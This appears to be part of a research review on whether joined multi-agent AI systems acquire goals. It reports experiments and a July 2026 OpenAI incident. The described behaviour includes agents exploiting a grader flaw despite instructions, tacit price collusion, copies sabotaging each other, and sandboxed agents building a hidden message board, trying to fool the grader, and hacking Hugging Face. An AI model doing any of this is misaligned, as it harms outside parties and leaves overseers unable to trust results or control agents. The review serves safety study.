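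In the purchasing system, the instructions supply the goal, the forecaster and the price-comparing worker supply awareness, the orchestrator plans, and the payment tool acts. Because of the payment tool, the system buys timber every week and finds another supplier when the usual one runs out, instead of only giving advice.

This separation could make such systems safer, because people can read a goal written in a file and get plans from a component with no stake in the result. But owencb thinks it may be hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it goals of its own, which could distort its plans. *Decomposing Agency* raises many more questions than it answers, according to a later review by one of its authors.

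A system assembled in this way has a system-level goal only if its memory, queue, pass mark and schedule together steer it towards an outcome that none of them specifies, as in the case of the hand-carved benches.

A goal can also be in a layer outside the agents. Liss and colleagues simulated about 60,000 visits to a financial firm's website, with one agent as the firm's chatbot and another as a sceptical visitor. An outer program learned by trial and error which of four approaches, such as explaining compound interest or suggesting questions to ask, the chatbot should take with each kind of visitor. The program received a reward of 1 if the visitor asked to speak to an adviser and had become less resistant, and 0 otherwise. With the outer layer, 78.1 per cent of visitors did so, compared with 46.1 per cent when the chatbot had only a written prompt.

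The experiment is weak evidence about real customers because the outer layer also limited how much resistance the simulated visitor could express in each turn, which no firm can do to a person. It does illustrate how someone could read both agents' prompts and miss a formula that strongly affects how their conversations end.

### When one part's task displaces the goal

When a system splits a goal into tasks, a temporary subgoal can come to dominate the overall goal, even if every component follows its instructions. The system then takes steps that look reasonable one by one but no longer help. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calls this *goal drift*. It can happen in a single agent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's first search finds the actress it needs to answer a question, but the agent then runs three more searches about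 the same film instead of moving on.

In Shen and colleagues' example with several agents, searchers look for the answer to a question and pass what they find to a verifier, whose job is to let through only correct answers. The searchers deliver an answer that already meets the goal, but the verifier rejects it as insufficiently certain. They revise it, and the verifier rejects it again. These rounds use up time and money, and the searchers may give up a correct answer. Shen and colleagues interpret this as the verifier giving too much weight to its own aim of admitting only answers that are beyond doubt.

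A simpler explanation is that the verifier is bad at recognising correct answers. One could test this by giving it stronger evidence for the same answer. A verifier that is merely strict should eventually accept the answer, while one that misreads it may not. On either explanation, this kind of goal drift shows how a system can depart from the goal all its agents were given without any of them disobeying. It does not show that the group has a goal of its own, because the fault lies in one component.

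Deployed coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already plan and check their work, but a system can depart from its plan, and a check at the end may come too late. Shen and colleagues therefore added a *steering agent* that monitors the work as it happens. After each update, it quickly estimates whether intervening would change the final result. If the estimate is high enough, it reasons at greater length and writes an instruction to the other agents. To train it, they restarted tasks from the same halfway point with and without various interventions, and rewarded the interventions that led to better final answers.

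A capable language model is not automatically a good supervisor. Without training for the role, a model raised scores by only 1.84 points on average across seven sets of questions. The trained model raised them by 6.66 points when it stepped in about once per task, and by 17.11 points when it stepped in as often as it could. In a team of agents with five roles, the untrained model made the results worse, while the trained one improved them by 5.34 points.

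The steering agent is also another component with a goal. That goal is a disposition learned from rewards, which nobody can directly inspect and edit. Because the rewards were for correct answers, the experiments provide little evidence about whether such a supervisor would keep a system within limits that people care about.

### When more agents help

Firms have less reason to build these systems if a single agent does the job better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the controlled study that proposed the 45 per cent threshold mentioned earlier, compared one agent with four kinds of group. In an *independent* group, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a *centralized* group, an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews it. In a *decentralized* group, the agents discuss the problem. A *hybrid* group has an orchestrator and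 some discussion between agents.

The researchers tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They used the same tools and prompts and matched the computing budgets, so a single agent could work for more rounds than each member of a group.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with an orchestrator | Relative change with independent agents |
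|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Across all tasks and all four kinds of group, the average change was −0.3 per cent, but individual results varied widely. The records of the work help explain why. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks and crafted the wall. An orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing. The financial tasks divided well because one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed operations. The orchestrator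 then combined their findings.

The study also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent groups and 4.4-fold in groups with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, but groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent. The larger figures also did not help predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the groups, so they support central control less strongly than they seem to.

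The 45 per cent threshold is better treated as a tendency than as a rule. On the command-line tasks, a single agent scored well below the threshold, but adding an orchestrator made results worse. A single agent scored well above it on the office tasks, yet a decentralized group did 5.6 per cent better. The full statistical model explained about 37 per cent of the variation in results on data not used to build it, though it identified the best arrangement in 87 per cent of new cases.

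No group had more than four agents, and the models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested larger groups on building web applications. Each agent processed the fewest tokens (pieces of text) in groups of about eight, but the total kept rising as more agents joined. Token counts measure cost rather than speed, so a firm in a hurry might still pay for twenty agents.

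These results suggest that firms have good reason to connect agents for work that divides naturally into separate tasks, but little reason to do so when each step depends on the last. A purchasing system does both kinds of work.

### Whether tools stay tools

The components in these experiments are limited, and some researchers think they could stay limited however capable the whole system becomes. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no service needs every ability. For general ability, he argues, a society needs a way to develop new services as people ask for them. Developing AI is itself a collection of tasks that AI services can increasingly perform. If AI services can do this work, a single agent with broad goals adds nothing that people would need, because it would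 have to perform the same functions, only hidden inside one system.

Drexler applies this to curing cancer, a standard example of a dangerous goal to give an AI. A very capable agent with only that goal might steal resources or experiment on kidnapped people. But medical research consists of many jobs, from designing experiments to running clinical trials, and separate systems could do them while people decided which projects to fund. Rival systems could propose plans and criticise each other's. Drexler also expects pressure for efficiency to remove abilities that components don't need.

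The best-known opposing argument predates Drexler's report and answers a different proposal. Holden Karnofsky had proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool, like a map program that calculates the best route and displays it. An agent would calculate the best action and then carry it out. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools would lose out to agents, for two reasons.

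One reason for removing people from the process is economic. If a person's approval takes up a share *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. When approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed. As the machine improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining time. Once approval takes 90 per cent of it, removing the person makes the process ten times as fast. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, people at first chose most of the moves and later picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, and people now mostly prepare the computer's opening moves.

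Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can decide which data to examine, how long to think or which experiment to run learns more than one that must take whatever it is given. An agent can also do everything a tool can, since it can choose only to give advice. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool do the work itself.

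Someone who has a very large model trained to predict fixed data can save time by running it in a loop and giving it access to a bank account. This creates economic pressure to build agents, even if one critic is partly right that the hardest thinking still comes from such models and that agents mostly put them to use.

Drexler and Gwern disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by "agent". Gwern means a system that acts without waiting for a person, such as the program that buys timber every Monday. Drexler argues against a unified agent that improves itself and pursues broad goals in the world. Drexler accepts that machines will take over fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. The two disagree about slow, important decisions. Drexler expects leaders to keep making those, because an AI system that can make an excellent decision can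 also offer people excellent options. Gwern expects people to lose the skill to judge the options and end up approving whatever the system offers, which a later section discusses.

Drexler's argument also has gaps that matter for joined systems. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that further study is needed on how to prevent agent-like behaviour from arising when services interact. Someone who simply wants more money might also prefer one agent that earns it unsupervised to a collection of services that each need directing.

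### What deployed systems show

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. By 2026 the leading products were agents that plan, act and check their own work in a loop. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because customers want it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents, though "exploring" may mean little more than trying one out.

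Drexler can also claim some success, because systems with many components now dominate and orchestration is central to them, as his more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out. He argues that a component with a bounded task has no reason to seek power, since finishing a job on time and on budget is not an open-ended aim. He also argues that rival planners, critics and monitors would make it hard for components to conspire.

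This is a good argument about individual components and deliberate conspiracy, but it is less convincing about the purchasing system. Each task there is bounded, but the trigger starts a new one every Monday, so the system as a whole has no last task, and the memory file carries preferences from each task to the next. Drexler answers that people should review and revise the plans, which works as long as they check every place where the system stores its goals.

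Many engineers want the combined system to pursue an objective. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*, by Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), defines "system intelligence" as the ability to organise many components into a coherent whole that adapts and pursues a shared aim. They find that methods for dividing work, coordinating agents and tracking progress are increasingly common in software, science, health care and business. Systems that keep changing their own structure between runs are still rare, so people probably still decide which components exist and how they connect in most deployed systems.

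## Experiments on what groups of AI agents do together

Most of the tests described so far compared how many tasks a group of agents and a single agent finished. Researchers have also begun to run groups for hours and watch how the agents treat one another. These experiments have repeatedly produced group behaviour that nobody asked for, though they have not shown a system-level goal. Three mechanisms account for much of this behaviour: agents copy what others have left in a shared record, competition puts agents that show restraint at a disadvantage, and copies of one model tend to make the same choice. Any of these can make a group look as if it has a plan, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

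### Searching for bugs and building a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports one of the better results for groups. The company gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum and the same instruction to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities, while independent agents, each sent to a particular part of the code, found 21.

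The gap is smaller than it looks, partly because the group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings were also outside the core code, where Anthropic had not told the independent agents to look. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. Still, only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, and the agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of bug, although they had started from the same prompt. This modestly supports the claim that a joined system can do more than its parts. It is no evidence of a system-level goal, because Anthropic gave every agent the goal of finding vulnerabilities.

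Bug-hunting is easy to divide among agents, because a bug that one agent misses doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, where each agent's code had to work with the others'. The games were all bad. It made little difference whether the prompt let the agents form their own teams, gave them set roles or put one in charge as chief executive.

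The models failed in different ways. Eighty agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the most recent model tested, both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. *CooperBench* (2026) found that even two coding agents coordinate poorly when they work on overlapping features of one program and can only send each other messages.

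The largest test took place on MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, posted 2,158 very difficult exam questions there through agents disguised as ordinary users. Of these questions, 98.4 per cent got no comments. The discussions reached the right answer on 0.14 per cent of the questions, while GPT-5.2 alone answered 7.0 per cent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone 15.7 per cent. Even on the 35 questions that attracted comments, the discussions did worse than either model alone.

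Li and colleagues then made the tasks easier to find out what had gone wrong. They posted 103 school-level maths problems and scattered the necessary facts across the comments. Ninety-three of these posts got no reply from other agents, but 11 of the 12 attempts at a solution were correct. In 50 other threads, an agent only had to read the last number and post the next one. Thirty-five of these threads got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the others continued the count.

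So the agents could often do the work but had no particular reason to. This is good evidence against the idea that a large enough group of agents will become intelligent, or develop a shared purpose, just because its members can communicate. It is weaker evidence about a firm's purchasing system, where the scaffold makes each component read what the previous one wrote.

Poor coordination also counts against strong claims about system-level goals. A system can keep reaching an outcome that none of its components aims for only if the components respond to each other reliably enough that blocking one route leads them to another. Agents that abandon conflicting changes or ignore each other's posts are unlikely to do this. But this argument depends on agents continuing to coordinate poorly, and Sonnet 5 already coordinated much better than Sonnet 4.6.

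### A cheat that spread in 27 minutes

Agents influenced each other much more strongly in a Google DeepMind case study of how groups collaborate. As Clark recounts in *Import AI 472* (2026), the researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements, which ranged from simple problems to open conjectures. An automatic grader checked the proofs, and the system added every proof it accepted to a shared library that the agents could read. The agents could also post on a public board and message one another privately. Their instructions forbade cheating and said that any agent that tried it would get no credit.

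In the first 57 minutes the agents properly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader that let invalid proofs pass. Within another 27 minutes the grader had accepted bogus solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

DeepMind sorted the agents into four groups:

| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw despite their instructions | 9% |
| Refused at first, then used it | 5% |
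| Refused and protested | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The method spread through the shared library, where agents that went to learn good technique found the fraudulent proofs, worked out the trick and saved it in their own notes. Some agents that had refused to cheat then gave in because of competition. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted proof, so an honest agent could work hard on a real proof and lose the problem to one that had cheated with hardly any effort. Some agents also saw that the cheats went unpunished and decided that the warning in their instructions was a bluff.

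The 24 agents that objected to the cheating could not stop the 14 that cheated. The objectors warned other agents, filed bug reports and proposed repairs, and one stopped work in protest. But nobody at DeepMind read the reports during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or reopen a problem.

The agents that cheated already had a reason to want credit, since solving problems was their task, and the cheating could spread because any agent could copy the trick. This explains the behaviour without assuming that the group as a whole had the goal of getting every problem marked as solved. The Next Web notes that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so this set-up seems to produce it fairly reliably. But the recurrence does not show that the group would have found another way to the same result if DeepMind had blocked the trick.

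DeepMind could have ended the run at any time, so it never lost control in the sense used here. But a person who checked the run once an hour could have missed the whole episode, and the agents that noticed it lacked the power to intervene.

### High prices without an agreement

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a simulated market. They all sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. The cheapest seller in such a market usually gets the sale, so competition should push the price close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

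Some arithmetic explains how sellers can do this without an agreement. Suppose two furniture firms each earn 50 a month while both keep their prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 90 that month, but its rival then cuts prices too and each earns 10 a month from then on. Let δ be how much a firm values money next month compared with the same amount now, where 0 means not at all and 1 means equally. Over time, keeping the price high is worth

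50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ),

while undercutting is worth 90 + 10δ / (1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when

δ ≥ (90 − 50) / (90 − 10) = 0.5.

Two firms that each value next month's money at least half as much as this month's therefore each have a reason not to undercut the other, as long as they expect retaliation. Customers pay more, and neither firm needs any goal except its own profit.

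*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind to predict when high prices would break down. It tests this prediction on agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1, with some told to maximise profit over a long period and others to care only about the present. The table compares the resulting prices with the level sellers would reach if each considered only the current round.

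| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about the market | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices mostly fell when one seller became short-sighted or more sellers joined, much as one would expect from the sellers' individual incentives. If the group had been steering towards high prices, it should have found some way to keep them up. The exception was groups of three sellers, where prices rose, though these groups took longer to settle on a price.

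Keppo and colleagues found almost no collusion among five sellers, whereas Anthropic found it in groups of up to eight. The markets and models differed, but the way a firm sets up its agents can also matter a lot. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set one price each round. Agents that saw only a summary, and set the probabilities of charging various prices over the next 25 rounds, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. A regulator who examined only the model and its prompt could therefore miss what determines the price.

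Bichler and colleagues also describe behaviour that looks more like steering. When agents faced a simple program that kept undercutting them, they set high prices for the program to follow, which kept market prices from falling to cost. But this was one agent pursuing its own profit, so the goal belonged to a single component rather than to the system as a whole.

Small changes in a prompt's wording may matter too. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of three sellers that could broadcast messages to one another. They ran it for ten rounds, five times with each of three prompts. Prices rose or stayed high in one run with the basic prompt, in none when the prompt also advised the agents to value long-term returns, and in three when it also gave them a patient personality. With only five runs per prompt, these differences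 could easily be chance.

Competition can hurt the competitors as well as their customers. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total exceeded 20, the server cut every request according to the rule

amount received = amount requested × (20 / total requested)².

If all five agents request 4 units, each gets 4. If all request 8, each gets 8 × (20/40)² = 2. An agent that asks for more usually gains at the others' expense, so each has an incentive to ask for too much. The agents overloaded the server with every prompt, even when told to put avoiding an overload ahead of their own results. Each agent's wish for more computing power explains the overload, which left every agent worse off, although a group goal of overloading the server would predict the same behavior.

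Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents could coordinate secretly. Two agents tried to pass a hidden number through messages that a third agent checked, and they failed in all ten runs. But the agents used GPT-4o mini, a weak model even at the time, and OpenAI's agents did find unauthorised ways to communicate in mid-2026.

### Copies that make the same choice

Agents can also act alike without copying or competing with each other. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic also asked agents to write short stories on any subject, and in several runs, several agents called the first story they submitted "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

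These coincidences are harmless, but similar ones can bring down a system. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. The agents probably sent so many requests because they were competing, and so many used the same tactic at once because they were similar.

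Cutting off all contact between agents is the clearest way to separate this mechanism from imitation. A trick that spreads through a shared library would then stay with the agent that found it, while copies of the same model would still tend to choose alike. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents running the same model failed the same task. One failed 39.4 per cent of tasks and the other 37.2 per cent. If their failures were independent, both would fail in about 24 per cent of the cases where at least one did, but both failed in 90 per cent of them. The overlap was also strong in arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work, so errors passed from one to the other cannot fully explain it.

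Agents from different companies also failed together more often than chance would predict, though less often than copies did, so part of the overlap must come from tasks that are hard for any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than they would by chance. If the furniture firm's three checkers run on the same model, their three votes may be little more reliable than one, and buying the checkers from three vendors would only partly solve the problem.

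Agents can become more alike when they talk to each other. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that wrote code, assessed job applicants and reviewed scientific papers. The agents tended to conform to the majority and move towards extremes, and their views became harder to change as discussion continued. In the hiring task, biased agents continued to influence the group long after the researchers had removed them. Mixing different models did not reduce these risks. The hiring result suggests that removing a faulty component may leave its effects behind, much as the purchasing system's memory file can preserve a preference that nobody holds any more.

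However, copies of the same model do not always behave alike. DeepMind's 100 agents all ran one model, yet some cheated while others protested. This may be because they had different mathematical personas and came across the trick at different times, if at all.

Acting alike does not by itself make a group an agent. If a thousand identical thermostats turn on the heating at the same moment, they may overload the power grid, but each one is only controlling the heating in its own room.

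### Teams that lose what their members know

A group can also perform worse than its members' combined knowledge should allow. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse candidate, but each agent also held private facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts were misleading. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

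Huang and colleagues found that one sentence could have a similar effect. Five agents worked in turn on a patient's treatment plan. The second proposed the correct plan from medical guidelines, and the third, in the role of a senior doctor, proposed a wrong one. The final plan was still correct in all ten runs, but it was wrong in all ten when the researchers told the last two agents that the doctor was highly experienced. In another test, GPT-4o asked for clarification of an ambiguous travel or trading request when it worked alone, but never when it was part of a chain of agents. The researchers ran each version of this test only three times.

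These failures are evidence against the claim that joining agents makes them more capable. They also mean that testing each agent's safety separately may not predict what the group will do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks in which the most profitable answer was harmful. Ten were consulting jobs, such as raising a bank's profits from loans, based on real American enforcement cases. The other two were software tasks, one of which was to recommend news articles when the false stories attracted the most views.

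Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on the rules of conduct that Anthropic trains its models to follow. Human raters scored 74 of the consulting proposals for ethics without knowing their source. The teams' proposals averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap on the automatic score.

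The records suggest two causes. Managers split the work into pieces, and an agent that only had to prepare financial projections rarely thought about who the plan might hurt. Agents with a broader view did raise objections, but their colleagues ignored the emails, stopped writing to them, and went ahead with the proposal without them.

This looks a little like a system that steers around obstacles, since an agent's refusal did not stop the proposal. But every agent had the task of producing the proposal, so the individual agents already had that goal. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consulting jobs and in a task about treating sepsis, but stayed the same size in the news task. The researchers found no consistent gap in the OpenAI models they tried. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group may lack the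 safety properties of its members. These results support that argument, but whether it happens depends on the model and the task.

### Copies with incompatible instructions

Agents with similar dispositions can still end up in conflict. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own software as a rival's.

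Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of their runs, although they sometimes locked each other out first. In many of the truces, with various models, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in.

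These fights count against the idea that copies of a model will naturally unite behind a common purpose, but some of the truces raise a different concern about control. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust, one of the three languages, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. When it won, the other two gave up their assigned tasks. The group had not formed a new goal, since the winning goal was one agent's own instruction. But if three managers in a company had given those instructions, two of them would have found that the agents had dropped their instructions without consulting them.

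## The July 2026 OpenAI incident, in which isolated agents organised themselves

In most of the experiments above, researchers gave the agents a forum, a shared library or some other way to communicate. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI that had no permitted way to contact one another built a message board without being asked to. About 1,200 agents used it within five days. About 700 of them went on to take part, also without being asked, in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

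Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises its own investigation and was accompanied by a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published. They had to rely on AI models for most of the reading, and these sometimes made mistakes, so the general course of events is more certain than any single anecdote.

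### From a note to a message board

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but the sandboxes shared a server from which agents could install software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note on the server asking others to upload the file. It thought a reply was unlikely, but the next day, according to OpenAI, other agents began to discover notes like this one, and over time they added their own.

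Something similar happened on the public internet in mid-June. Clark reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' task involved looking things up on the web, and they were supposed to read pages but not write to them. They found a way to write, then asked each other for answers, pooled their results and shared tricks for getting around their restrictions. Their activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI learned of it, and OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident. In Clark's account, the agents mostly helped one another cheat and did not have the coordinators or long projects that appeared in July.

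OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening on its own server. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced unusual network traffic to agents using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the server fail. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted its tests on 7 July.

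The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each task names a piece of software and a weakness in it, and the agent must use that weakness to obtain a hidden string of characters called the flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days.

By the evening of 8 July, one agent had concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that it could create folders on the rebuilt server and that other agents were using the server too, so it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents saw it and replied by creating their own folders. The resulting message board soon overtook a smaller one that already existed elsewhere on the server. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had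 posted over 70,000 messages and files.

### A shared problem and a coordinator

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without hacking anything. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But some of them had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check their transcripts to see how they had found the flag. The agents spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not make.

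This false belief gave agents with different tasks the same problem of convincing the imagined grader that they had found their flags properly. It also gave some of them less to lose. An agent that had already seen its calculated flag considered itself "poisoned", because it expected the grader to find the flag in its transcript and fail the agent. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags.

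About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent took over the research. It decided to build a way to delegate work instead of doing everything itself. It gave other agents three lines of research: replacing the software under test with an easier version, tampering with the records that the grader would see, and interfering with the grader directly.

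Wijk and colleagues estimate that this successor sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to the successor.

The successor was influential, but it did not run the group as an orchestrator runs a purchasing system. Other agents made most of the assignments, and the successor's share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent two days later. Other agents also led the intrusion into Hugging Face. One posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Another made a technical breakthrough, then began to assign agents to different "lanes" of the attack. The successor also assigned some of the work, hoping that Hugging Face's systems were connected to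 the software under test. It seems to have lost interest when the agents it sent to check found no connection.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example concerns the grader, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped working, so a lone agent could never see it run. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the board when grading began. Many attempts failed, but eventually an agent with technical help from about half a dozen others received a message containing the beginning of the command that ran the grader.

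This supports the claim that a joined system can do more than its parts. Still, the agents had not found a general way to fool the grader by 13 July. Wijk and colleagues also could not tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

### Rules the agents made for one another

As more agents joined, they needed ways to avoid spoiling each other's work. They began to mark messages with words such as HOLD, to ask others to wait, and VETO, to block a proposed action. Some shared resources had an "owner", the only agent that was supposed to change them.

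In one case, a team had placed a modified copy of test software on the server, and only its owner, agent B, was supposed to write to that location. The copy disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had its own copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how a teammate had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over.

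The rules often worked less well. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. During the intrusion, one agent's programs kept blocking a queue that others needed, and it ignored their requests to pause. OpenAI concludes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". The agents also acted on bad forecasts. Their sandboxes sometimes restarted, and one agent told a whole team, on very little evidence, to prepare for the next wave of restarts, which did not come when the agent had predicted.

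Some conventions spread because agents copied each other. On 9 July, an agent created a folder as its personal mailbox, but nobody left a message in it. About five hours later, another agent created its own mailbox, apparently independently, and this one did receive messages. A third agent looked at such a mailbox and decided to copy the pattern. By 13 July, the board held more than 19,000 messages in mailboxes.

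On the last of those days, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so others could check that the same agent had written them. Nineteen agents signed 429 messages that day, though at least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Agents that later found the board also adopted the practice.

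Nobody at OpenAI wrote these rules, but *The Hermon Moment* points out that words such as "veto" and "owner" came from the human writing on which the models had trained. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this similarity may be why agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense.

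### Agents that took risks for the group

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its task. The successor often appointed a long-running agent as a "recruiter", which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

One agent promised to take down its own test software to see whether the server would replace it with the easier version. If the experiment failed, the agent could not get the original back and would almost certainly fail its task. It reasoned, "We should obey collective", but later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent answered that the volunteer was already poisoned and so had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The volunteer decided to go ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it took the software down.

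In another experiment, an agent tried to force its own sandbox to restart and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the others had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

This looks like strong devotion to a group, but a little arithmetic suggests that much less would be enough. Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing its own task. It also thinks that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. Going ahead costs it 0.02 expected passes and gives the others 300 × 0.01 = 3. If *w* is the weight it puts on another agent's pass compared with its own, volunteering is worthwhile when

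3*w* > 0.02, or *w* > 0.007.

An agent that cared even one per cent as much about the others' results as about its own would volunteer. Some agents reasoned roughly this way. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then decided that its own prospects were "near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational.

Agents with more to lose were sometimes more careful. The agent that had proposed the report-back program installed an ambitious version of it, but later judged that this might make its own task fail. It deleted the program minutes before submitting its answer.

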